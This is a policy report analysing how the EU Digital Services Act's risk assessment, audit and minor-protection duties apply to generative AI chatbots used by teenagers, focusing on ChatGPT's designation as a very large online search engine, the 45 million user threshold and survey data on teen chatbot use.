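# The EU Digital Services Act's risk assessment and audit duties applied to generative AI services used by teenagers

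## The duties of very large online services and the arrival of chatbots used by teenagers

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets duties for companies that carry, store or spread other people's information online, from internet access providers to social networks. The duties depend on the type and size of the service, and the heaviest apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must look every year for large-scale harms that their services may cause, reduce those harms, and pay an outside firm to check the work. These harms include harm to minors, meaning everyone under 18. According to European Sources Online, the regulation entered into force on 16 November 2022, the European Commission designated the first very large services on 25 April 2023, and the rules have applied to all online intermediaries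 since 17 February 2024.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after the EU's institutions had signed the DSA, so the law has no category for chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission nevertheless designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Teenagers (here, people aged 13 to 17) use ChatGPT heavily.

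### How the duties grow with the service

The DSA's broadest category is the intermediary service, which covers firms that transmit, cache or store data for their users. Every intermediary must publish a contact point, state in its terms what it restricts, and respond to orders from authorities. A hosting service, such as a cloud storage company, stores information at a user's request. It must also give people a way to report illegal content and give reasons when it removes something. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads what it stores to the public, as Instagram and YouTube do. Platforms, except those run by small firms, must handle complaints about moderation, label advertising and explain how their recommender systems rank content. If minors can use a platform, Article 28 requires it to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them.

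Very large platforms must meet the duties in Articles 33 to 43 in addition to every duty described so far. The DSA defines search engines separately and imposes few duties on them until they reach 45 million users, when Articles 33 to 43 apply to them too. ChatGPT became subject to those articles as a very large search engine.

This report mostly covers risk assessment, mitigation and audit, but very large online services have other duties too. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists the duties to offer a recommendation option that does not rely on profiling, keep a public repository of advertisements, give vetted researchers access to internal data, and report on content moderation twice a year.

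### The yearly cycle

The central duties follow one another in a fixed order.

1. The Commission designates the service. Providers publish their EU user numbers every six months, and the Commission acts once the average reaches 45 million. The extra duties start four months after it notifies the provider. They end if the service then spends an uninterrupted year below the threshold.
2. The provider assesses its systemic risks under Article 34, by the end of those four months and at least once a year afterwards. It has to consider the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and negative effects on minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. The risks may come from the design of the service or from the way people use it. A new assessment is also due before the provider launches a feature that is likely to have a critical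 impact on these risks.
3. The provider reduces the risks it has found. Article 35 demands measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and offers examples, among them changes to the design of the service, tests of its algorithms, age verification and parental controls.
4. An independent auditor checks the provider's compliance at least once a year, at the provider's expense, and gives an opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor that does not give a clean positive opinion must recommend changes.
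5. The provider replies. Within a month of receiving the recommendations it writes an audit implementation report, which states what it will do about each one. It may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead.
6. The provider publishes the results. It sends the documents to the regulators as it completes them, but the public version of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report and the reply may wait until three months after the provider receives the audit report. It may take out confidential information first.

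Because of the last step, the public sees a service's risk assessment rather late. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT is due in January 2027. If the first audit takes the full year, it will finish around January 2028. Parents and teachers may then have to wait until the spring of 2028 to read how OpenAI judged the risks to teenagers at the start of 2027, though OpenAI is free to publish sooner.

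### Who does what

As ChatGPT's provider, OpenAI identifies the service's risks, decides how serious they are and chooses the remedies itself. It also chooses its auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2023), which contains the detailed rules for audits, defines the auditing organisation as one that the provider has contracted. The auditor reports on compliance but cannot order the provider to do anything.

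The Commission enforces the top-tier duties. It designates services, reads the reports, and can demand further information, open proceedings and impose fines. It works with the Digital Services Coordinators, the regulators that member states appoint to apply the DSA nationally. The most important coordinator for each provider is the one in the country where the provider has its EU base. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* reported that this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán for ChatGPT and Reddit, and the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets for Roblox. The three designations brought the number of very large services to 28.

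The same coordinator decides who counts as a vetted researcher. Vetted researchers work at research organisations, are independent of commercial interests, and may obtain non-public data from a very large service to study systemic risks. Unlike the auditor, they choose their own questions. Because the provider writes the risk assessment and hires the auditor, vetted researchers and the Commission's powers to demand information are among the few checks that do not start from the provider's own account.

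### How a chatbot works, and why it differs from a feed

A generative AI service is a consumer product that produces text, images or speech in reply to prompts. Its core is a trained model. In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers over a very large body of text until the model predicts the next word fragment well. Further training on examples of good and bad replies shapes its tone and its refusals. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The provider adds several layers around the model. Standing instructions, which the user normally does not see, set the chatbot's role and limits. Safety filters scan prompts and replies and can block them. A memory function stores details from earlier conversations and inserts them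 into later ones. Web search fetches pages and adds their text to the material the model uses to compose its answer. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that ChatGPT users no longer have to select a search mode, because the system searches automatically when a query seems to call for one.

A change in any of these layers can change the answer. Even when none of them changes, the same question may produce different replies, because the software usually draws each fragment at random, weighted by its probability.

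A social media feed ranks posts that people have already written, and thousands of users may see the same one. Anyone can report a harmful post, a researcher can look it up, and a moderator can remove it for everyone. A chatbot generates each reply in response to a prompt, and usually only one person reads it. Deleting a bad reply leaves the model just as likely to produce a similar one for the next user. Conventional search is closer to a chatbot than a feed is, but it still returns a ranked list that others can inspect. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that a synthesised answer makes it harder to tell which sources the system favoured. Even with memory switched off, a chatbot can still personalise its replies, because a teenager may mention an illness, a mood or a home town and every later reply in that conversation can draw on it.

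EU Kids Online (2026), a network that has surveyed children's internet use since 2006, argues that earlier media carried messages between people, whereas a chatbot takes the place of one of those people. It also notes that the two kinds of product now overlap. Snapchat includes a chatbot called My AI, which several interviewees were surprised to find in the app without having installed anything.

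### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

Good EU-wide figures on teenagers' chatbot use do not yet exist. The EU Children's Participation Platform's *Eurobarometer survey on teen's screen use and mental health* (2026) covers 26,297 teenagers aged 13 to 18, interviewed across all member states in March and April 2026. Its key findings divide online time into social media, gaming, schoolwork, streaming and messaging, with no separate figure for chatbots. In July, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, announced in *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026) that it was still gathering data on young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support and life advice.

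The best substitute is the EU Kids Online survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16, which ran between April and November 2025 in 17 European countries, 14 of them in the EU. In the month before the survey, 78% of those aged 13 to 14 and 86% of those aged 15 to 16 had used generative AI. National differences are wide even in the older group, from 65% in Ireland to 98% in Italy. (The Czech result is 100% at every age, which looks like an artefact.)

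Other surveys report higher use, partly because their questions cover any use at all. Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), based on an online panel of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 questioned in January 2026, puts use at 86% in France, 87% in Sweden, 89% in Ireland and 92% in Germany. In France, the figure is 82% at ages 13 to 14 and 92% at ages 15 to 16. EU Kids Online, which had a younger sample and a narrower question about the past month, puts use in Ireland at only 40%. Those differences explain part of the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat any single national figure as settled.

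The German JIM study surveyed 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 between May and July 2026. It found that 92% had used AI applications, and three quarters of those users had turned to AI for homework or learning (EconoTimes, *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications*, 2026). For Austria, *Neue Studie* (Kaiser-Müller, 2026) reports that 94% of those aged 11 to 17 had used AI. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used product in the Austrian study, at 90%, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini and 11% for Microsoft's Copilot. The young people whom EU Kids Online interviewed in 15 countries also named ChatGPT far more than any other product, and most of them used free versions.

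Daily use is much less common than occasional use. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 539 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain in April 2026 and found that 38% used AI every day or most days. Each country had fewer than 150 respondents, so the pooled figure is more reliable than the national ones. In Austria, 24% used ChatGPT daily. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) polled teenagers aged 13 to 17 in late 2025 and found about 20% daily users in France and 36% in the United States. The poll included only teenagers who had already tried a chatbot, so the shares among all teenagers must be lower.

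A large general survey of exactly the 13-to-17 age group is available only for the United States. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. American teenagers spread their use across more products than Austrian teenagers do. Digital Watch's *Three in ten US teens now use AI chatbots every day* reports that 59% use ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI.

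Schoolwork and finding information are the most common uses nearly everywhere. In the four-country survey by Della Volpe and colleagues, 56% of teenagers looked for information and 48% got help with schoolwork. In the EU Kids Online survey, which includes younger children, about a third had used AI to explain or summarise a long text and a third to write an essay or story for school. A 17-year-old Italian girl told its interviewers that ChatGPT was "basically my new Google". According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Als Lernhilfe oder Freundin* (2026), over 80% of the young Germans in the JIM study regarded chatbots as a kind of search engine, but over 40%, depending on age, also regarded them as an adviser.

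Personal use is harder to measure because the answer depends heavily on the question asked. Better Internet for Kids (2026) published results on social uses from the Austrian study, which had 500 participants, and *DAK-Suchtstudie untersucht Jugendtrend* (2026) presents a study of minors by the German health insurer DAK-Gesundheit.

| Survey | Respondents | Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
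| EU Kids Online | 9–16, 17 countries, 2025 | Talking about worries and getting advice, past month | 15% |
| Della Volpe and colleagues | 12–17, four EU countries, 2026 | Personal advice | 18% |
| Della Volpe and colleagues | Same | Companionship | 5% |
| Ipsos bva | 15–16, France, 2026 | Any intimate or personal matter | 38% |
| Ipsos bva | 17–18, France, 2026 | Any intimate or personal matter | 56% |
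| Better Internet for Kids | 11–17, Austria, 2025 | Friendly conversations | 24% |
| Better Internet for Kids | Same | Flirting | 19% |
| DAK-Gesundheit | Minors, Germany, published 2026 | Relief from loneliness | almost 8% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, United States, 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

Companionship in the strict sense is rare in these figures, but asking a chatbot for advice about a quarrel or a bad day is fairly common, especially among older teenagers. Parents seem to overestimate companionship. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 20% of parents thought teenagers used AI for this purpose, four times the share of teenagers who said so, and that parents underestimated how much teenagers use it to find facts. A smaller group relies on chatbots more than the averages suggest. According to DAK-Gesundheit, over 30% of young Germans with symptoms of depression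 use AI to counter loneliness. This percentage cannot show whether the chatbot makes their situation better or worse, but a risk assessment that looked only at the typical homework user would miss them.

The August 2026 designation covers the chatbot that European teenagers use most and classifies it as a search engine, which is how most of the young Germans in the JIM study also think of chatbots. It is less clear how far duties written for search engines and platforms apply to a private conversation about a bad day. It is also less clear which other services used by teenagers fall outside these duties, and whether a yearly audit can test a product that gives each user a different answer.

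## Which legal category a chatbot falls into

Article 28 requires online platforms, but not search engines, to protect teenage users. If ChatGPT were an online platform, OpenAI would have had this duty even before the August 2026 designation. A function of ChatGPT that fits no category may fall outside the DSA.

### Testing a chatbot against Article 3

Article 3 of the Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, defines three kinds of intermediary service: "mere conduit" (transmission), caching and hosting. All three definitions refer to information that a user provides. A chatbot composes new text instead of passing on someone else's, so hosting is the only one of the three that it could plausibly be.

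The chatbot's replies do not meet the definition of hosting, because the user requests them but the model supplies them. Hacker and colleagues made this argument in 2023. They also relied on a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a provider can lose its hosting status by giving up its neutrality, for instance by promoting what users have posted. A provider whose model writes the text is less neutral than one that promotes users' posts.

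Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept the objection for replies but not for prompts. Users write the prompts, OpenAI stores them, and users can later reopen, share and continue their conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that anyone who types a prompt implicitly asks OpenAI to store it, as the definition of hosting requires. They point out that recital 14 of the DSA uses the phrase "direct request" to explain dissemination to the public, while the definition of hosting omits "direct". Their argument works well for saved conversations and uploaded files, but less well for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user has chosen not to save them.

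Even if prompts make ChatGPT a hosting service, that classification does little to protect teenagers. Lorente and Gardhouse see the main risks in prompts and in the instructions that users write for customised versions of ChatGPT. That is plausible for someone trying to trick the model into giving forbidden instructions. But when a 14-year-old asks about losing weight and receives dangerous advice, the harm comes from the reply, which the hosting definition does not cover.

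To count as an online platform, ChatGPT would also have to spread users' information to the public at their request. This means making the information available to a potentially unlimited number of people without further action by the person who provided it. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation does not qualify. Users can create a link that lets anyone who has it read a conversation, but Lorente and Gardhouse think this does not qualify either, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed of shared conversations.

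Lorente and Gardhouse reach a different result for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding instructions and files. Creators can list a custom GPT publicly, which lets any registered user find and use it. A service that requires registration still counts as public if nobody decides individually whom to admit. They therefore classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform.

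OpenAI could reply that the directory of custom GPTs falls outside the definition of an online platform, which excludes dissemination that is only a minor feature of another service and cannot, for objective technical reasons, work without that service. It could also point out that a person using a custom GPT mostly reads text written by the model, not by the GPT's creator, so the objection by Hacker and colleagues would apply here too. Neither reply is obviously right, and the Commission has not publicly ruled on custom GPTs.

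An online search engine must be an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering queries on any subject and in any form. It must return results "in any format" in which related information can be found.

With web search switched on, ChatGPT meets nearly all of these conditions. It takes queries on any subject, and the definition does not require a list of links. Some publishers block OpenAI's crawler, but the words "in principle" allow for gaps in coverage. Lorente and Gardhouse note that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

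Without web search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training and consults no website. Lorente and Gardhouse still consider it a search engine, because its parameters work somewhat like an index and both services answer users' questions. They cite research which found that, for many factual relations, a fairly simple mathematical operation on the model's internal state approximates how it recalls the fact. The analogy stretches the DSA's text a long way, because it is hard to describe a process that visits no websites as a search of all websites. Lorente and Gardhouse themselves call the DSA's reference to indexed information potentially problematic for this mode.

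The condition that a search engine must be an intermediary service is also awkward, and was before chatbots existed, because websites rather than users supply most of what a search engine shows. Recital 28 mentions search engines among the services that can benefit from the DSA's liability exemptions, but only to the extent that they qualify as a conduit, a cache or a host. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list search engines separately, but the final law does not. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines must be hosting services because they store queries to personalise results, though other scholars disagree.

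This gap is a poor reason to exclude ChatGPT. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing despite it, and a reading that excluded every search engine would leave the articles on very large search engines with nothing to apply to. The gap does matter for smaller duties, because some of them apply only to hosting services.

### The Commission's reasoning

In two sentences of its press release, the European Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is therefore "a hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. Two days later, Mast (2026) noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. "Hybrid" is not a category in the DSA. Mast, who works on the regulation of digital communication at the Leibniz Institute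 for Media Research, takes the word as a sign of how hard the Commission found the classification.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, supports the Commission's conclusion. Under its recital 119, a chatbot may serve to provide an online search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites, combines the results with its existing knowledge and generates a single answer from several sources. A recital only guides interpretation, and this one belongs to a different law. But it is good evidence that the EU's legislators had considered products like ChatGPT by 2024 and did not think a single generated answer prevented them from counting as search engines. However, the recital applies to a chatbot only "to the extent that" it performs such searches.

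Several lawyers had argued for the same result before the decision. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi called for a functional reading of the definition, which gives more weight to a service's purpose than to its technical design. They argued that a chatbot scans the relevant websites on the user's behalf and returns a shortcut to their content. They also pointed out that the Commission had used a "functional approach" to decide who counted as the provider when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. Mast also considers the classification defensible, because the words "in any format" favour a functional reading and many people use chatbots to search.

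Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi also cite harm to the media as a reason to classify ChatGPT as a search engine, because chatbots draw readers away from news sites. This is the weaker part of their case, since a service can be harmful without being a search engine. Designation depends on the category of the service and the number of its users, and the provider assesses the risks afterwards.

The classification of ChatGPT's search function is now settled for practical purposes, because the wording of the definition, recital 119 and the Commission's decision all support the same classification. A court could still review it, and according to Verfassungsblog, no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI as of February 2026.

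### Whether conversation without search is covered

Much of what teenagers do with ChatGPT involves no web search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries. A teenager might ask for a youth centre's opening hours, which calls for a search, and then in the same conversation describe a quarrel at home, which probably does not.

The press release supports two readings. On the broad reading, the whole of ChatGPT is a search engine because it can search. The Commission designated "ChatGPT", not "ChatGPT search", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. On the narrow reading, only the search function is a search engine. OpenAI's published user figure counts only users of search, recital 119 contains a limiting phrase,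 and under recital 15 of the DSA the rules apply only to those of a provider's services that fall within their scope.

The Commission has designated only part of a product before. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking component but not for its messaging service. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting posts to an open-ended audience, but excluded private messages. Both decisions follow recital 14, under which the platform category excludes messages between a limited number of people selected by the sender but can include public groups and open channels.

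These precedents apply only partly to ChatGPT. They show that the Commission can designate a service for one function without regulating everything in the same app. But the Commission left out private messages because an online platform, by definition, disseminates information to the public. A search engine does not have to do this and normally shows its results to one person, so the privacy of a ChatGPT conversation is no reason to leave it out. ChatGPT's functions are also harder to separate. A WhatsApp user can see whether a text is a channel post or a private message, but ChatGPT's replies come from the same model and appear in the same window whether or not they draw on a search.

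The risk assessment under Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system of the search engine. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of chat even if the Commission had designated only search. According to the press release, the Commission's own powers similarly extend to the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

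If that argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine have a safer one. They argue that the design of the underlying model also affects the quality and reliability of answers that use search, so OpenAI would have to examine the model anyway. An assessment on this basis would cover, for example, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, since this can distort those answers. But it might miss harms that build up only in long personal conversations, such as a teenager's growing reliance on the chatbot for comfort.

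Neither the Commission nor a court has publicly settled the question. The broad reading looks more workable. Under the narrow one, the rules could apply to one reply in a conversation but not the next, and OpenAI could shrink the regulated part of its product by making the system search less often. But the broad reading is hard to fit to a definition that is about searching websites, and OpenAI has a respectable argument for the narrow one. OpenAI will have to take a position in its first risk assessment.

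### Four kinds of product

ChatGPT is only one of the arrangements in which teenagers meet a language model, and the others fit the definitions differently.

**A chatbot with web search.** The reasoning on ChatGPT applies to any general chatbot that searches the open web. Mast expects the Commission to designate others with comparable functions once they cross the user threshold. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon also reads the decision to mean that ChatGPT is in the category because it can search, whatever OpenAI calls the product. Below the threshold, such a chatbot has the few general duties of a search engine and no duty to assess systemic risks.

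**A chatbot inside a designated service.** According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission indicated in October 2025, before it had decided about ChatGPT, that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a provider built them into a service that the Commission had already designated. The AI answers in Google Search are the clearest example, because they appear among the results of a designated search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's researcher access rules to study whether these answers draw readers away from news sites.

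The legal category of Grok on X is also fairly clear. X is a designated platform, Grok's replies can appear there as public posts, and the Commission is already investigating how X introduced it. The category of Snapchat's My AI is less certain, because users talk to it much as they message friends, and Snapchat's designation excludes messaging. For the duties to cover My AI, the Commission would have to treat it as a feature of the platform or as a related system.

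Meta AI's legal category can depend on where a teenager opens it. On Instagram and Facebook, it operates inside designated platforms. WhatsApp is designated because of its Channels feature, which has little to do with a private exchange with Meta AI. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta has introduced features that let users share their conversations publicly, so the chatbot might even qualify as a platform in its own right. The standalone apps and websites for Grok and Meta AI are not covered by the designation of X or Instagram merely because they run on the same model. Each needs its own classification and user count.

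A companion chatbot is designed for continuing personal conversation, often with an invented character. If it does not search the web, it is not a search engine on any ordinary reading of Article 3. Whether it is a platform depends on who creates the characters. Some services let users design characters and publish them for others to talk to. These characters resemble custom GPTs, but the case for treating the service as a platform is stronger because a library of characters can be its main attraction and not a minor feature. If the service is a platform, its provider owes minors the protection of Article 28, unless the provider is a micro or small enterprise, which Article 19 exempts.

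A company that writes all its characters itself does not disseminate anything on behalf of its users, so it is at most a hosting service for their prompts. No article of the DSA would then require it to make the conversations safe for minors. As a result, two companion chatbots could hold the same conversation with the same 13-year-old, and only the one with a public library of user-made characters would fall under Article 28.

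Many firms pay to send their users' prompts to a model that another company runs. For example, a homework app may pass a pupil's question to one of OpenAI's models and display the reply under its own name. The homework app's own functions determine its legal category. The August 2026 decision names ChatGPT, not the models behind it, so it does not appear to cover the homework app. If a designated platform uses the same model, the model may count as one of that platform's related systems, whose risks the platform's provider has to assess. Similarly, under Recital 13, a cloud company does not itself disseminate a website's content to the public merely because it supplies the website's infrastructure.

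In the last two cases, a teenager may have an intimate conversation with a capable model without any provider having to assess systemic risks. A large user base would not change this for a service that is neither a platform nor a search engine, because the user threshold applies only to those two categories.

### What the search engine label leaves out

The text of the DSA does not support the assumption, made in some commentary on the designation, that Article 28 now applies to ChatGPT. Article 28 is addressed to "providers of online platforms accessible to minors" and sits in the DSA's section on online platforms. Within that section, Article 24 expressly extends some duties to search engines, such as publishing user numbers, but Articles 25 to 28 do not. The Commission's press release draws the same distinction, stating that Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT were already subject to the general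 duties for platforms and search engines "respectively".

| Duty | Services covered | ChatGPT as a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the terms of use so that minors understand them (Article 14(3)) | Intermediaries aimed at minors or used mostly by them | Only if minors are the main audience or most of the users |
| Accept reports of illegal content, give reasons for restrictions, alert police to suspected crimes that threaten life (Articles 16–18) | Hosting services | Disputed |
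| Handle complaints and take part in out-of-court settlement (Articles 20–21) | Online platforms | No |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (Article 25) | Online platforms | No |
| Label advertisements and explain recommendations (Articles 26–27) | Online platforms | No |
| Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors; show them no advertising based on profiling (Article 28) | Online platforms | No |
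| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors (Articles 34–35) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from January 2027 |

It is disputed whether a search engine counts as a hosting service under the DSA. The answer decides whether OpenAI has to follow the DSA's procedure for handling reports of specific illegal items, and whether it has to alert the authorities under Article 18 when a user's messages point to a planned attack. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gave the removal of illegal content as an example of what the designation demands, but the designation itself adds a less direct duty, to assess and reduce the risk that the service spreads illegal content.

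For teenagers, Articles 25 and 28 are the more important protections lost. Article 25 bars platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to make free decisions. If a chatbot on a platform answered a teenager's goodbye with a plea to stay, a regulator could ask whether this broke a prohibition, whereas with ChatGPT it would have to ask whether OpenAI identified the practice as a systemic risk and responded reasonably. Consumer and data protection law may also forbid the practice, and Article 25 does not apply to practices those laws cover.

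Article 28 also bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know, with reasonable certainty, to be minors. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation. OpenAI must consider advertising in its risk assessment, but the Article 28 ban does not apply to it.

Articles 34 and 35 partly make up for the lack of an Article 28 duty on search engines, and the Commission can use its Article 28 guidelines as a guide to good protection. But the protection of minors on a search engine still depends on whether the service meets the size threshold and on a risk assessment the provider writes itself, whereas any platform above the small-firm exemption must protect minors whatever its own assessment concludes.

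Some gaps come from definitions that legislators wrote with user posts in mind. "Content moderation" means action against information provided by users that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. On a literal reading, OpenAI moderates content when it blocks a prompt but not when it blocks a reply, since the reply comes from its own model. Its public reports on content moderation could then leave out the filters on replies, which matter most to a teenager.

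If Lorente and Gardhouse are right about custom GPTs, Articles 25 and 28 already apply to that part of ChatGPT. This would not require a new designation, because both articles apply to ordinary platforms as well as very large ones. But the protection might cover only the custom GPTs in the public directory, so a 15-year-old using one would lose it on returning to an ordinary chat.

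## The 45 million user threshold and services with mostly young users

The DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of the users' ages. A platform with 40 million users does not have these duties, even if most of its users are teenagers.

### How providers count their users

Under Article 24, providers of online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly number of EU users at least every six months. The average covers the previous six months. Providers calculate the figure themselves, but the Commission or the national coordinator can ask for an up-to-date figure and an explanation of the method. Small firms that run platforms don't have to publish the figure, but they must still answer these requests.

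The DSA counts "active recipients", which it defines separately for online platforms and search engines. On a platform, they are people who ask it to host something, such as a post, or who see content it hosts and disseminates. On a search engine, they are people who submit a query and see indexed information. Recital 77 gives guidance on how to count them. One visit in a month is enough, and the visitor needs no account. Where possible, a provider should avoid counting someone twice for using both the app and the website. It may leave out bots, and it does not have to track people in order to count them.

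The user count measures how many people a service reaches, not how much they use it. A 15-year-old who looks up one football score in a month counts as much as one who spends three hours a day on the service.

Averaging also delays when a fast-growing service reaches the 45 million threshold. Suppose a new chatbot has 10 million EU users in its first month and gains 15 million in each of the next five. By the sixth month it has 85 million users, but its six-month average is 47.5 million.

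The threshold of 45 million is about 10% of the EU's population. Recital 76 treats this as the point at which a service's risks may have a disproportionate impact in the EU, and the General Court relied on that reasoning in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). Article 33 (reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*) requires the Commission to adjust the number if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level of about 447 million. The threshold will therefore stay the same unless the population rises to roughly 470 million or falls to roughly 425 million. The Commission would make the change by delegated act, a rule that it adopts under powers in the original law and that the Parliament or the Council can block.

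Article 33 also lets the Commission set a counting method by delegated act. Neither power allows it to set a lower threshold for services that attract minors, or to give young users more weight than adults.

Providers do not have to publish their users' ages either, so nobody can use the published figures to find the services with the most teenage users. Article 24 requires only a total, and Article 42 adds a breakdown by member state once the Commission has designated the service. Some providers publish less than a total, such as the stock photo site Pexels, which states only that its average for January to June 2026 was below 45 million.

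### ChatGPT's figures

OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT search only. For the six months to 30 September 2025, it reported about 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI specified that these were users of the search capability and "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Kroet, *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*). For the six months to March 2026, the figure was 159.1 million, up 32%. PPC Land (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, the only other designated search engines. The Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the methods behind them (PPC Land, 2026).

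ChatGPT search had more than two and a half times the threshold number of users in the period ending September 2025. The Commission designated it 11 months after that period ended, and the extra duties begin four months after designation. Teenagers will therefore have used a service above the threshold for at least 15 months before OpenAI has to assess its systemic risks.

A separate count of search users made more sense when people had to choose a search mode. Now that the system starts searches automatically, a person may enter or leave the count without noticing. The 159.1 million excludes a teenager who talks to ChatGPT every evening about problems at home but never triggers a search, while it includes a classmate who triggers one by asking once for a train time.

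It is hard to tell how many people the search figure leaves out. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a rate of 46% for queries that trigger a search. If each query independently had that chance, someone who sent five queries in a month would have a 95% chance of being counted, and the search figure would be close to the total. But one person's queries tend to be similar, and someone who mainly wants conversation may rarely trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU user base.

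Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because search is available to all of them and the system, not the user, decides when to search. This would not change ChatGPT's own designation, since its search users alone number three and a half times the threshold, but it could determine whether a smaller competitor is designated. If only users who triggered a search counted, a chatbot with 50 million monthly users would fall below the threshold if six million of them never did, and its provider could cause this by making the system search less often. However, the definition of an active recipient requires that the person has seen indexed information, and a user who has never triggered a search has not obviously done so. A delegated act on counting could settle how to treat such users, within the limits of that definition.

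### Why a service for teenagers stays below the line

Eurostat's population figures put the number of EU residents aged 13 to 17 at roughly 24 million. Even if all of them used a service every month, it would need another 21 million users, nearly half its total, from other age groups to reach the 45 million threshold. The 13-to-17 population would have to be almost twice as large for a service used only by that group to reach it.

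In the EU Kids Online survey, about four in five teenagers had used generative AI in the past month. Applied to the whole EU, that is around 20 million teenagers across all products, less than half the 45 million users a single product needs to reach the threshold. Companion chatbots are even further below it. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 5% of teenagers in four EU countries used AI for companionship. The same share across the EU would be about 1.2 million teenagers, less than 3% of the threshold, and they would be divided among several products.

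A hypothetical service with 40 million EU users, half of them minors, reaches 20 million minors. Another with 46 million users, 1% of them minors, reaches 460,000. Only the second has to assess its risks to minors and pay for an audit, because it is above the 45 million user threshold.

Regulating the larger service can be justified because Article 34 also covers illegal content, elections and public health. If the smaller service is a platform, its provider must still protect minors under Article 28. But if it is a search engine or only a hosting service, its provider has neither that duty nor the duties tied to the 45 million user threshold.

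According to PPC Land, Roblox, a games platform with a large audience of minors, declared 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold. If its average user count fell by 3.5% and stayed there for a year, its provider would no longer have to carry out risk assessments and audits, although nearly as many children might be playing. The Commission has already ended one designation, that of the pornography site Stripchat, in May 2025.

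### Character.AI

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. In 2025 the company reported about 20 million monthly users worldwide, which would have been less than half the threshold even if all of them had lived in the EU, so it did not have to assess systemic risks or undergo an audit. Its public library of characters probably made it an online platform, with duties to minors under Article 28 unless the company was small enough to be exempt.

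In November 2025, after US lawsuits over the deaths of young users, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, leaving them more limited features such as making stories. The DSA's rules for services with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU did not apply to Character.AI, so they were not a reason for the change.

Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In November, TechSpot reported that 42 American attorneys general opposed a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for under-18s' accounts and data.

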